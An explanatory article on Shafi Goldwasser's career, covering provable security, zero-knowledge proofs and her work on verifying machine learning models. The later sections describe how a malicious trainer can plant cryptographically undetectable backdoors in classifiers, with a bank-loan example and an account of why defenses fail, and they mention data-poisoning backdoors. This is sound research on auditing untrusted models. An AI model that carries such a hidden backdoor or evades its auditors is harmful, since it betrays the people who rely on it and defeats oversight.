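# Shafi Goldwasser's career and work, from cryptography to trustworthy machine learning

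## Who is Shafi Goldwasser, and what has she done in her career?

Shafi Goldwasser (born 1959) is an Israeli-American theoretical computer scientist. She works on cryptography and computational complexity (the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem), and since the mid-2010s she has also worked on machine learning. In the early 1980s, she and Silvio Micali, a fellow graduate student at Berkeley, mathematically defined what it means for encryption to be secure against attackers with limited computing power. With Charles Rackoff, they then introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser and Micali shared the 2012 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing.

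In her work on machine learning, Goldwasser assumes, as cryptographers do, that the other party may be hostile. She studies what a user can verify about a model trained by someone else who may have had bad intentions. In August 2026 she and her colleagues Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai announced the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on AI whose designers define its safety properties in advance and guarantee them by construction.

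### Hard problems and trained models

Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product, called factoring, appears to be very hard, although nobody has proved it. Cryptographers build on unproved but well-tested beliefs of this kind. A hardness assumption is the belief that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. An algorithm is efficient if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input. An efficient adversary is any attacker whose computation stays within that limit, whatever the attacker's strategy. The definition has to be this broad because, as Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, told Communications of the ACM, security is often a negative property: the designer has to show that someone else *cannot* do something. Testing known attacks doesn't show that, since the next attacker may have a new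 one.

A reduction establishes that a scheme is secure, assuming that the problem it rests on is hard. It is a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve that problem. Michael Rabin found a simple one in 1979. Suppose an attacker can break a scheme only by taking square roots modulo 77, the product of the secret primes 7 and 11. This means finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by 77. An attacker with a program that does this can also use it to factor 77. The attacker picks a random number, say 10, whose square, 100, leaves the remainder 23, and gives the program only the 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The program's input doesn't reveal which one the attacker picked, so half the time it returns 32 or 45. If it returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35. The greatest common divisor of 35 and 77, which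 takes almost no time to compute, is 7, one of the secret primes. An answer of 10 or 67 doesn't help, so the attacker tries again with a new random number. The same steps work for primes hundreds of digits long, so any program that broke the scheme could also be used for factoring. If factoring is hard, no such program can be efficient.

The guarantee holds only if the assumption is true. A large enough quantum computer would factor large numbers quickly, so cryptographers are moving to other problems, many involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces of many dimensions. Lattice problems are being attacked too, and on November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published new results on some of them, which it had found using AI. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) judged that the new quantum attack would need astronomical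 resources to threaten the systems now in use.

Machine learning produces programs through training. A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A bank might want a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, to label loan applications "approve" or "refuse". The training procedure compares the model's outputs with the known outcomes of past applications and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. No programmer writes the rule by which the finished model decides, and reading the numbers seldom reveals it. The bank can test the model on applications it held back from training, but a test covers only the inputs tried. If an outside firm trained the model, the bank has limited means of finding hidden flaws, much like someone who buys a cipher from a stranger.

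### Education

Goldwasser grew up in Tel Aviv and long thought she would be a writer. In high school she was drawn to physics because she could derive things from principles, whereas in mathematics she practiced techniques without being told what they were for. She described this to Rosen (2017), a fellow cryptographer, in *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Shafi Goldwasser*. Her mathematics teacher had earlier taught Adi Shamir, who became the "S" in RSA.

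She arrived in the United States in the summer of 1976 and enrolled at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh without applying. Her brother, who was studying there, told his professors that his sister was coming for a year and was good at math, and they offered her a place. She had never seen a computer before her introductory Fortran course, in which students punched each instruction onto its own card. She received a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics in 1979, according to *Shafi Goldwasser* (2018), a Carnegie Mellon profile marking her honorary doctorate from the university.

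She went from Pittsburgh to the University of California, Berkeley, where she earned a master's degree in 1981 and a doctorate under Manuel Blum, a complexity theorist who later won the 1995 Turing Award. She met Micali there in 1980, and Blum advised him too. One of their joint projects was a way to play poker securely over the telephone, and according to the Jewish Women's Archive's *MIT's Shafi Goldwasser wins "the Nobel Prize in computing"* (2013), it led them to a method for encrypting single bits of data. Her thesis was titled *Probabilistic Encryption: Theory and Applications*. She received the doctorate in 1984, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Shafi Goldwasser FRS*, and by then she already had a faculty job.

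### MIT, the Weizmann Institute and her students

Goldwasser joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1983. In 1993 she took a second professorship, at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, Israel, and she held both for decades. In 1997 MIT made her the first holder of its RSA Professorship. According to MIT News' *Goldwasser appointed to new professorship* (1997), part of the money for the chair came from the company that licensed the patents on the RSA encryption system from the university.

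Much of Goldwasser's influence has come through her doctoral students. Johan Håstad later proved exactly how close to the best answer an efficient algorithm can get for several well-known problems, assuming P ≠ NP (that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve). Salil Vadhan became a leading theorist of randomness in computation. Amit Sahai works on obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that it still runs but hides how it works. Elette Boyle and Tal Malkin are also cryptographers.

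The work of three other students is more closely related to her later questions about AI. Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum wrote a 2008 paper with her on how a weak computer can check the work of a much stronger, untrusted one. Rothblum kept working on the problem, and the Blavatnik Awards' *Guy Rothblum* credits him with a theory for efficiently verifying sensitive computations on untrusted remote machines. Vaikuntanathan did much to make homomorphic encryption practical. This kind of encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it. He has since founded a company and an institute with her.

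### Prizes

Goldwasser has twice won the Gödel Prize, which rewards outstanding papers in theoretical computer science. She first won in 1993, the year the prize began. She shared it with Micali and Rackoff, and with László Babai and Shlomo Moran, who had separately developed a similar idea. Both groups showed that a proof can be a conversation in which a checker with limited computing power asks a prover random questions.

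Nine people shared the 2001 prize: Goldwasser, Uriel Feige, László Lovász, Shmuel Safra, Mario Szegedy, Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani and Madhu Sudan. They had found an unexpected connection between such proofs and approximation. One example is the problem of finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. Theorists already believed that no efficient algorithm always finds the largest group. The new results implied, under a standard hardness assumption, that no efficient algorithm can always find one close to that size either.

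The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Goldwasser and Micali the 2012 Turing Award, which they shared and which carried $250,000. The ACM said that the two had "pioneered the field of provable security" and so laid the mathematical foundations of modern cryptography. MIT News reported that the award also recognized their advances in complexity theory. In 2018 they shared the BBVA Foundation's Frontiers of Knowledge Award with Rivest and Shamir. Goldwasser became the North American laureate of the L'Oréal-UNESCO For Women in Science awards in 2021, and the organizers singled out her work on approximation, according to MIT News (2021).

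Goldwasser became a member of the US National Academy of Sciences in 2004 and the National Academy of Engineering in 2005, and a fellow of the Royal Society in London in 2023. The Royal Society lists five contributions: probabilistic encryption, zero-knowledge protocols, a test for prime numbers using elliptic curves, hardness of approximation, and property testing. Property testing is the closest of these to machine learning. A property tester examines a small random sample of a huge object, such as a network with billions of links, and decides whether the whole object has some property or is far from having it. The honors are otherwise for her work in cryptography and complexity, and they are not much of a guide to how her results on AI will fare.

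### The Simons Institute

On January 1, 2018, Goldwasser became director of the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at Berkeley, succeeding its founding director, Richard Karp. She held the post until August 2024. She also joined Berkeley's faculty, where she held the C. Lester Hogan chair in electrical engineering and computer sciences, according to the Infosys Prize's *Prof. Shafi Goldwasser*.

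The institute opened in July 2012 with $60 million from the Simons Foundation. It mainly brings researchers to Berkeley for a semester at a time to work together on one topic. More than a thousand visiting scientists took part in its first five years, and the ACM's group for theorists called it "a game-changer for theory," according to Berkeley News' *Shafi Goldwasser Appointed Director of the Simons Institute*. Machine learning was already among its topics before she became director, alongside quantum computing, genomics and evolutionary biology. Under her direction, the institute ran a summer program on the foundations of deep learning in 2019 and, in 2020, a semester on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

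Her associate director at the start, Peter Bartlett, specialized in statistical learning theory, which studies when a model that fits its training examples will also do well on new ones. The field usually assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples and that whoever trained the model did so honestly. A cryptographer would not accept either assumption without an argument, and much of what Goldwasser has since proved about machine learning concerns what happens when one of them fails.

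In December 2026, Fortune introduced Goldwasser as Leighton Professor of Mathematics at MIT. That note is the best evidence for her current chair, since it is recent and appeared above her own article. MIT ILP's *Prof. Shafrira Goldwasser*, an undated profile from the university's industrial liaison program, instead lists her as RSA Professor in the department of electrical engineering and computer science. She was still a professor at the Weizmann Institute while she was running the Simons Institute, but whether she remains on Weizmann's active faculty is less certain.

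### Duality Technologies and Project CETI

In November 2016 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and several colleagues founded Duality Technologies to bring homomorphic encryption to market, and she became its chief scientist. A hospital, for example, might want a statistical analysis that only an outside company can run, but have no right to show that company its patients' records. With homomorphic encryption, the hospital sends the records in encrypted form, the company computes on them without seeing their contents, and the hospital decrypts the result. The computation is slower than it would be on plain data, which has long been the main obstacle to using the method widely.

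Duality also gives Goldwasser a financial interest in some of what she recommends. In a Fortune article, she argued for more cryptography in the age of AI, and the magazine disclosed above it that she co-founded Duality and that the company sells cryptography products. Her interest is worth keeping in mind, but it is no reason to dismiss the argument, most of which follows from positions she held long before the company existed. She has also advised other firms, including Algorand, a blockchain company that Micali founded.

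Project CETI, which Goldwasser helps lead, is further from her usual work. This interdisciplinary effort, launched publicly in 2021, aims to work out what sperm whales communicate to one another with their clicks. Translation software for human languages has traditionally learned from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing. Nobody has such pairs for whales, so a model would have to learn from recordings of whales and whatever biologists can observe of their behavior, and no bilingual speaker could check its translations, however fluent.

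## What did she and Silvio Micali change in cryptography?

Around 1980, cryptographers usually called a public-key system secure if nobody knew how to recover messages from it. Goldwasser and Micali required that an eavesdropper learn nothing useful about a message, not even one bit, and that the designer prove this by a reduction from a hard problem. RSA, the best-known public-key system, could not meet this stricter standard in its original form because it encrypted the same message the same way every time.

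### The flaw in deterministic encryption

In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a second key secret for decrypting. Suppose Alice uses her broker's public key to send a one-word answer, and an eavesdropper knows that the word is "yes" or "no". If encryption is deterministic, the eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the same public key and see which result matches Alice's encrypted message. The tutorial *Probabilistic Encryption using the Goldwasser–Micali (GM) method* (2018) describes this attack for a one-bit message. A longer key doesn't help, since the eavesdropper doesn't need to break the cipher.

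In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) raised two broader objections to the encryption systems of the day. Those systems might fail to hide certain kinds of messages, and they might reveal partial information about others. Goldwasser and Micali compared them to a handkerchief over the face, which would not stop you from recognizing your own mother or seeing a stranger's height and hair color.

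The mother stands for messages of a special form. Rabin's reduction needs a program that finds roots for the squares of random numbers, and real messages are not random numbers. Imagine a program that could decrypt only English sentences. Given the square of a sentence, it would return the sentence the attacker started with. Given the square of a random number, it would almost never find a root that spelled out English. Such a program would expose messages written in English without helping anyone factor, so Rabin's proof does not rule it out.

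The height and hair color stand for partial information. For example, when the powers of 3 with exponents 1 to 6 are divided by 7, the remainders are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. If 7 is replaced by a suitable prime hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to recover the exponent from the remainder. But anyone can find out whether the exponent is even, because even exponents give the squares modulo the prime (2, 4 and 1 for the prime 7), and there is a fast test for those. So a function can be hard to reverse and still reveal the last bit of its input. In poker over the telephone, one such bit might be the color of a card. Richard Lipton had found a leak of this kind in an earlier poker scheme by Shamir, Rivest and Leonard Adleman.

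### Semantic security

In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), the journal version of their paper, Goldwasser and Micali defined the property they wanted, semantic security, by comparing two games. In the first, the adversary guesses some fact about a message without seeing the ciphertext. The best strategy is to name the most likely answer, which wins 90 percent of the time if Alice says "yes" 90 percent of the time. In the second, the adversary sees the ciphertext and chooses which fact to guess. The encryption is semantically secure if no efficient adversary can win the second game noticeably more often than an adversary can win the first. More precisely, the adversary's advantage must shrink faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length as the key gets longer.

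The definition covers every fact about the message, however likely the sender is to choose each message. Claude Shannon had defined perfect secrecy in similar terms in the 1940s, but against adversaries with unlimited computing power. Meeting his definition requires a secret key that is as long as the message and can be used only once. By limiting the adversary to efficient computation, Goldwasser and Micali got nearly the same guarantee from a short key that the receiver can publish and reuse.

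No deterministic public-key system can satisfy the definition, since the eavesdropper can always test a guess. Goldwasser and Micali solved this with probabilistic encryption, in which the sender uses fresh random bits for each message. Each message then has an enormous number of possible ciphertexts, all of which decrypt to it. An eavesdropper who encrypts "yes" will almost certainly get a different ciphertext from Alice's even if Alice did say "yes", so a mismatch is no evidence about what she said.

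They also gave a second definition that is easier to work with, in which a system is secure if no efficient adversary can find two messages whose encryptions it can tell apart. They proved that any system that meets this definition is also semantically secure, and cryptographers now usually prove security using this definition.

### Encrypting with squares

Their own scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The receiver picks two secret primes, here 7 and 11, and publishes their product, N = 77. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random number r that shares no factor with 77 and sends r² modulo 77. To encrypt a 1, the sender picks r the same way but sends −r² modulo 77.

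| Random r | Sent for bit 0 | Remainder modulo 7 | Sent for bit 1 | Remainder modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 73 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 68 | 5 |

The receiver, who knows the factor 7, divides each ciphertext by 7 and checks whether the remainder is a square modulo 7. Those squares are 1, 2 and 4. The ciphertexts 4 and 9 leave remainders 4 and 2, so they decrypt to 0, while 73 and 68 leave 3 and 5, so they decrypt to 1. Negating a square to encrypt 1 works for 77 because −1 is not a square modulo 7 or modulo 11. For other values of N, the receiver may have to publish a different non-square for the sender to multiply by.

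An eavesdropper who doesn't know the factors can still calculate the Jacobi symbol, which identifies numbers that are squares modulo one of the primes but not the other, so the scheme never sends those numbers. Of the 60 numbers below 77 that share no factor with it, 15 are squares modulo both primes and 15 are squares modulo neither. The first group are the possible encryptions of 0 and the second group are the possible encryptions of 1, and the Jacobi symbol is the same for all 30.

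The quadratic residuosity assumption is that, for large N with unknown factors, no efficient algorithm can sort such numbers into squares and non-squares noticeably better than random guessing. Carl Friedrich Gauss discussed the problem in 1801. Anyone who can factor N can solve it, but nobody has proved the converse, so the assumption could be false even if factoring is hard.

A cipher needs a problem that is hard on almost every try, and Goldwasser and Micali showed that recognizing squares is hard on average if it is hard at all. Suppose a program recognizes squares correctly 51 percent of the time. To classify a number q, an attacker multiplies it by the squares of many random numbers. The products are random squares if q is a square and random non-squares if it isn't. The attacker runs the program on all of them, counts how often it answers "square", and compares this with the count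 for random squares the attacker generated. A program that is right 51 percent of the time must answer "square" at least two percentage points more often for squares than for non-squares, so with enough samples the attacker can detect the gap and reliably classify any number.

To extend the proof to longer messages, suppose a program can tell encryptions of 0000 from encryptions of 1111. Changing one bit at a time turns 0000 into 0001, 0011, 0111 and finally 1111. In at least one of these four steps, the program's behavior must change by at least a quarter of the total difference. At that step only one number in the ciphertext changes, from a square to a non-square, so an attacker can put an unknown number in that position and use the program to classify it. Breaking the encryption of a whole message would therefore contradict the assumption that it is hard to tell whether a single number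 is a square.

The scheme makes messages much longer, because each bit becomes a number as long as N. With N at 2,048 bits, a common length for RSA keys today, a single eight-bit letter takes up 2,048 bytes. The proof also assumes an eavesdropper who only listens. Someone who can alter messages can turn 4 into 73 by changing its sign modulo 77, which flips the hidden bit without revealing it. The same structure lets anyone add encrypted bits without decrypting them, an early and limited case of homomorphic encryption. For example, multiplying the two encryptions of 1 in the table, 73 and 68, gives 36 modulo 77. Because 36 is a square, it encrypts 0, which is the last binary digit of 1 plus 1.

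### Proofs as conversations

A conventional proof is a text that a reader can check alone. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, compared this to a proof in a book and proposed studying proofs like those a lecturer gives in class, where listeners can ask questions. In an interactive proof, the prover may have unlimited computing power, but the checker has to be efficient and may flip coins. An honest prover can almost always convince the checker of a true statement, while any prover has only a tiny probability of convincing it of a false one. The checker needs to trust the randomness of its own coins, but not the prover.

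Their main example was proving that a number is *not* a square modulo N. A prover can show that a number is a square by revealing a root, but a non-square has no root to reveal, and the conventional proofs they knew of gave away the factors of N. In the interactive version, the checker secretly flips a coin and sends either a random square or a random square multiplied by the disputed number. The prover has to say which. If the disputed number really is a non-square, a powerful prover can always tell. If it is a square, both kinds of message are random squares, and the prover can only guess. (For 77 and the disputed number −1, the checker's messages are exactly the Goldwasser–Micali encryptions of its coin flips.)

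In this simple version, a dishonest checker could send a number of its own choosing, such as 42 for a suitable large N, and learn from the answer whether it is a square. The checker might not have been able to compute that itself. So in the full protocol, the checker must first convince the prover that it built its number according to the rules, without revealing which kind it built.

In Babai's version, the prover sees all the checker's coin flips. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later proved, rather surprisingly, that keeping the flips secret does not let a checker verify any more kinds of statements.

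### A zero-knowledge proof, step by step

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), the journal version of the paper, has a shorter example of a zero-knowledge proof, in which the prover shows that a number is a square without revealing a root. For instance, the prover might claim that 23 is a square modulo 77. The prover knows the root 10, since 10² = 100 leaves the remainder 23 when divided by 77, and wants to keep it secret.

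1. The prover picks a random number, say 6, and sends its square, 36.
2. The checker flips a coin.
3. On heads, the prover reveals 6, and the checker confirms that 6² is 36. On tails, the prover reveals 6 × 10 = 60. The checker computes 60² = 3,600 and 36 × 23 = 828, and confirms that both leave the remainder 58 modulo 77.

Neither answer alone reveals the root. The 6 is a random number unrelated to the root, and the 60 is the root multiplied by that number, which the checker doesn't see in the same round. But both answers together would reveal the root, since 60 divided by 6 is 10, so the prover has to pick a new random number for every round.

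If 23 had no square root modulo 77, no prover could have good answers ready for both heads and tails, because the same division of one answer by the other would produce a root. A cheat can therefore prepare for only one side of the coin and has at least a half chance of being caught in each round. The chance of surviving 20 rounds is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, and the checker can make that chance as small as it likes by asking for more rounds.

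To show that nothing leaks, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simulator, an efficient program that produces fake records of the conversation without knowing the secret. The simulator chooses the coin flip first. For heads, it picks a random number and uses its square as the prover's opening message, as an honest prover would. For tails, it picks the answer, say 5, and works backward to an opening message that fits. Dividing 25 by 23 modulo 77 gives 58, and the check succeeds because 58 × 23 leaves 25 when divided by 77. The simulator has produced the valid record "58, tails, 5" without using the secret number, 10.

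These fake records occur with exactly the same probabilities as real ones, so anything a checker could compute from a real conversation, it could also compute from one it made up itself. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrated the idea with a reporter who wants to phone a police officer about a crime. The call is not worth making if the reporter could already type out the likely conversation.

A dishonest checker might choose heads or tails based on the prover's opening message instead of flipping a coin. The simulator then guesses the choice, runs the checker's program on its fake opening message, and restarts the round if the guess was wrong. This takes two tries on average. Because only the simulator, not a real prover, can restart a round, fake records are easy to make even though cheating in a live conversation is hard.

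Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson extended zero-knowledge proofs far beyond squares modulo N. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, they showed that if secure encryption exists, every statement with an efficiently checkable written proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. They used map coloring, where the prover claims to have colored a map with three colors so that no two neighbors match. The prover shuffles the colors, encrypts each country's color separately, and lets the checker choose one pair of neighbors to uncover. If the coloring is valid, the checker sees two different colors, which carry no information after the shuffle. A false claim fails for at least one pair, so the checker is convinced after many rounds, with a new shuffle each time. Any statement with an efficiently checkable proof can be translated into a map-like network to color. The encryption has to be probabilistic,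 because otherwise the checker could encrypt the three colors and compare the results.

### Why even a rough answer can be hard

Goldwasser won her second Gödel Prize for applying interactive proofs to a problem unrelated to secrecy. In *Interactive Proofs and the Hardness of Approximating Cliques*, Feige, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how hard it is even to approximate the size of the largest clique in a network. A clique is a group of points that are all linked to one another.

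They began with a kind of proof that a checker can test by reading only a few randomly chosen places in a long text. If the statement is true, some text convinces the checker every time, but if it is false, every text fails more than half the time. The model grew out of earlier work by Goldwasser, Michael Ben-Or, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson, in which the checker questions two provers who cannot talk to each other.

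If the checker flips ten coins, there are 1,024 possible sequences of flips. A graph of these checks has a point for each combination of a sequence and a set of answers that the checker would accept. A line links two points if their answers don't contradict each other. A clique is a set of successful checks that could all come from the same text, and its size is the number of coin sequences for which the checker accepts that text. The largest clique has 1,024 points if the statement is true and fewer than 512 if it is false.

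No network built this way has a largest clique between 512 and 1,023. An algorithm that always estimates the size of the largest clique to within a factor of two would therefore show whether the statement is true, which would solve the hard problem the statement came from. Feige and colleagues repeated the checks to widen the gap from a factor of two to any constant factor.

The network has to stay small for the argument to work, so the checker must use few coins and read few answers. For a statement of length n, they got both down to about log n × log log n bits. With that many bits, an efficient approximation would make it possible to solve every problem with easily checked solutions in time slightly longer than the usual limit for an efficient algorithm. Arora and Safra soon closed that gap, showing that an efficient approximation would imply P = NP. Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy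 then extended the result to approximations off by a factor that grows as a power of the network's size.

### Checking a stronger computer's work

In these theories the prover may have unlimited computing power, which no real computer has. In *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum made the prover an ordinary server and the checker an even weaker client. The client sends the server a computation and wants to confirm the result without redoing it. In their protocol, the computation is a circuit made of layers, each calculating its values from the layer below. The server states the output. The client's random questions reduce that claim to one about the layer below, and so on down to the input, which the client has and can check. According to Mašková (2024), in a seminar handout on the paper also titled *Delegating Computation*, the server's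 work grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size, while the client's grows with the length of the input, the number of layers and only the logarithm of the circuit's size. The client therefore avoids a lot of work when the computation splits into many parallel parts, but little when each step depends on the one before. The guarantee does not rest on any hardness assumption, so even a server with unlimited computing power could not cheat.

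### Where the ideas are in use

Few people encrypt with the Goldwasser–Micali scheme today, but its definition of security has become the minimum that cryptographers expect of public-key encryption. Most now want a stronger version that also covers attackers who alter messages. In 2024 the US government's standards institute published a lattice-based standard, designed to resist quantum computers, that aims to meet this stronger version. Zero-knowledge proofs took longer to become practical. In 2025 Google announced that its Wallet app would use them for age checks, so people can prove they are old enough for a service without disclosing who they are. Some blockchain networks use related proofs to save work. One computer processes a large batch of transactions and publishes a short proof that it did so correctly, and the others check the proof instead of repeating the batch. Many of these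 systems keep nothing secret, even though their operators advertise them as "zero-knowledge".

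## Why did she turn to machine learning, and what has she proved about it?

Goldwasser turned to machine learning because models were starting to make decisions that people used to make, and she thought cryptography had tools for keeping this safe. She and her colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in certain models so that no efficient test will find it. She has also shown, for special cases, how to check a model with less data than it takes to train one, how to remove a backdoor without finding it, and how to train a model to prove that its answers are correct.

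### From hard problems to safe machine learning

Goldwasser (2019) said in *Safe Machine Learning*, a talk at Columbia University, that for decades success in cryptography often meant failure in machine learning, and the reverse. A good cipher is a function that nobody can learn from examples, so cryptographers looked for learning tasks that seem impossible. One of the most useful is learning with errors. Suppose someone picks two secret weights, 3 and 5, and publishes pairs of numbers with their weighted sums modulo 17. The numbers 2 and 4 give 6 + 20 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 9. Two exact examples are usually enough to solve for the weights. But if each published sum is off by a small random amount, so that the 9 might appear as a 10, the errors grow as the solver combines equations. With hundreds of weights and a much larger modulus, nobody knows an efficient way to find the weights.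 Homomorphic encryption relies on the difficulty of tasks like this.

Her first work on machine learning was about privacy. In 2015 Raphael Bost, Raluca Ada Popa, Stephen Tu and Goldwasser published *Machine Learning Classification over Encrypted Data*. A patient, for example, might want a diagnosis from a hospital's classifier without showing the hospital any medical records, while the hospital wants to keep its classifier secret. The four researchers built protocols that reveal the result only to the patient, and they did this for several common kinds of classifier, including decision trees. One of the encryption schemes they used was Goldwasser–Micali, from 1982. The protocols keep both the records and the classifier secret, but they don't assure the patient that the classifier is any good.

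By 2018 she was urging other cryptographers to join her. In her slides for a lecture to them, *Cryptography & Machine Learning*, she described the cryptography of 1981 as informal and more an art than a science, and named "Cryptography for Safe Machine Learning" as the next frontier. She gave her reasons most fully in the abstract of her NeurIPS talk that year, *Machine Learning and Cryptography*. She wrote that algorithms trained on large amounts of data could replace human decision processes, and that cryptographers could help keep the data private and verify the models. She hoped this would help ensure "the safe transition of power from human to algorithmic decision making". In *Robustness, Verification, Privacy*, Goldwasser (2020) added a third problem, protecting models against an adversary who picks the worst possible inputs.

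### Checking a model with less data than training one

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who offers a buyer an AI model with 80 percent accuracy. The buyer can confirm that figure with a few hundred labeled examples. It is much harder to find out whether 80 percent is good, because another model of the same kind might reach 95 percent. The seller may have been careless or may be withholding the better model. The buyer could find out by training a model, but wanted to buy one to avoid that work.

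In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues studied whether the buyer can judge a model with less data by questioning the seller. Both sides run efficient algorithms and can draw labeled examples from the same unknown source. The buyer should accept a model whose error is close to the lowest achievable by any model in a chosen class, and reject one whose error is well above that, however the seller behaves.

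A loan rule with a single income cutoff shows why this can be easier than learning. Suppose the seller points out that 5 percent of applicants earn under $30,000 and repaid their loans, and another 5 percent earn over $50,000 and defaulted. Any cutoff of $30,000 or more turns away everyone in the first group, and any lower cutoff approves everyone in the second. So every cutoff is wrong at least 5 percent of the time. The buyer can confirm this just by estimating two percentages, without searching for the best cutoff. If the seller's rule is wrong about 5 percent of the time, no other cutoff can do noticeably better.

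A single cutoff is already easy to learn, so the buyer saves little. For a more complicated class of models, the 2021 paper proves that verification needs significantly fewer examples than learning, even if the seller sends only one message. Its second positive result concerns rules built from a small number of parity checks, which test whether an input has an odd number of 1s in certain positions. Finding these rules from noisy random examples is another task that cryptographers assume is hard. The seller gets around this by requesting labels for inputs it chooses, and the buyer can then check the result over several rounds using only random examples.

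For a third class, however, verification takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor, so buyers can't assume in general that it will take fewer.

Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, later proved a limit on how many fewer examples verification can need than learning. The limit depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. If the buyer tolerates an error ε above the best possible, learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples, and verification takes at least on the order of √d/ε². For a class with d = 10,000, verification can reduce the number of examples by at most a factor of about 100, ignoring constants.

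Other researchers have moved from checking how well a model was trained to checking what its owner reports about it. Suppose a company states how often its model gives harmful answers, and an auditor wants to confirm the rate to within about one percentage point. Working alone, the auditor would need to judge on the order of 10,000 answers. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, reduced this to around 100, ignoring constants, by having the company judge all 10,000. In one protocol, the company states the total number of harmful answers and then the number in each half of the sample. The auditor picks a half at random, the company splits that count in the same way, and they continue down to a single answer, which the auditor judges. If a count is false, the count for at least one of its halves must also be false, so enough repetitions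 will expose a false total.

If the inputs come from real users, the auditor still has to collect all 10,000 but judge only about 100 of the answers. The result holds only for that source of inputs and that exact model, so any update to the model requires a new audit. Goldwasser is still working on such proofs. Couteau and colleagues cite two of her papers from 2026, *Interactive Proofs with Noisy Data* (with Noga Amit and Rothblum) and *How to Verify Probabilistic Consistency of Predictive Models* (with Orr Paradise, Oliver Richardson and Yoshua Bengio).

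### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these checks measure averages, and a model can do well on average while failing on rare inputs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagined a bank that hires a firm called Snoogle to train its loan classifier. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy tests, but Snoogle has kept a secret way to get any application approved. It sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

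Their definition of a backdoor involves two algorithms. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input very slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Goldwasser and Micali's second definition of secure encryption has the same form, with two encrypted messages in place of the two classifiers.

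How much they could prove depends on what the tester is able to see.

| What the tester can do | Models covered | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model on chosen inputs | Any classifier | Nobody can forge a digital signature |
| Read the weights and training data | Random Fourier feature models | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Read the weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random units | Finding a large clique hidden in a random network is hard |

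A tester who can only query the model and doesn't have the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, so their measured accuracy will match too. Even someone who has seen many altered applications can't work out how to alter a new one.

The guarantee against a tester who can read the weights is more surprising, since the bank might expect to find anything hidden in a model it can fully inspect. But it covers only simple random-feature models, which pass their input through a fixed set of randomly chosen functions. Training adjusts only how the model combines the results. Today's language models have many trained layers, and the proof doesn't extend to them. The paper leaves open whether the guarantee holds for other popular training methods.

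The result also affects attempts to certify that a model is robust. An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If a malicious trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in classifiers made by this method, the backdoored version has an adversarial example near every input. By the definition of undetectable, no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from the robust one. Any efficient test must therefore either certify some classifiers that are completely insecure or fail to certify robust ones.

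The paper calls its findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability in the delegation of learning". That is fair for audits in which the auditor can only query the model, but too strong for audits of the weights, where the theorems cover only two families of simple models. The theorems also don't show how often real trainers plant backdoors.

Goldwasser and her colleagues also considered defenses that don't require the bank to detect a backdoor. The bank could require Snoogle to prove that it followed a standard training procedure honestly, including every random choice. This would add a lot of computation, and it wouldn't help a bank that hired Snoogle for its expertise and had no standard procedure to specify. The bank could instead train the classifier a little further, but Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that some backdoors survive this. It could also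 add random noise to each application before classifying it, but Snoogle can plan for the noise if it knows about it, and the defense works only if the bank knows roughly how large Snoogle's changes to an application are.

### Attackers who can only tamper with the data

Snoogle controls the whole training process, but many attackers can only slip bad examples into someone else's training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that these attackers cannot get cryptographic protection for a backdoor if their secret enters training only through the labels of those examples.

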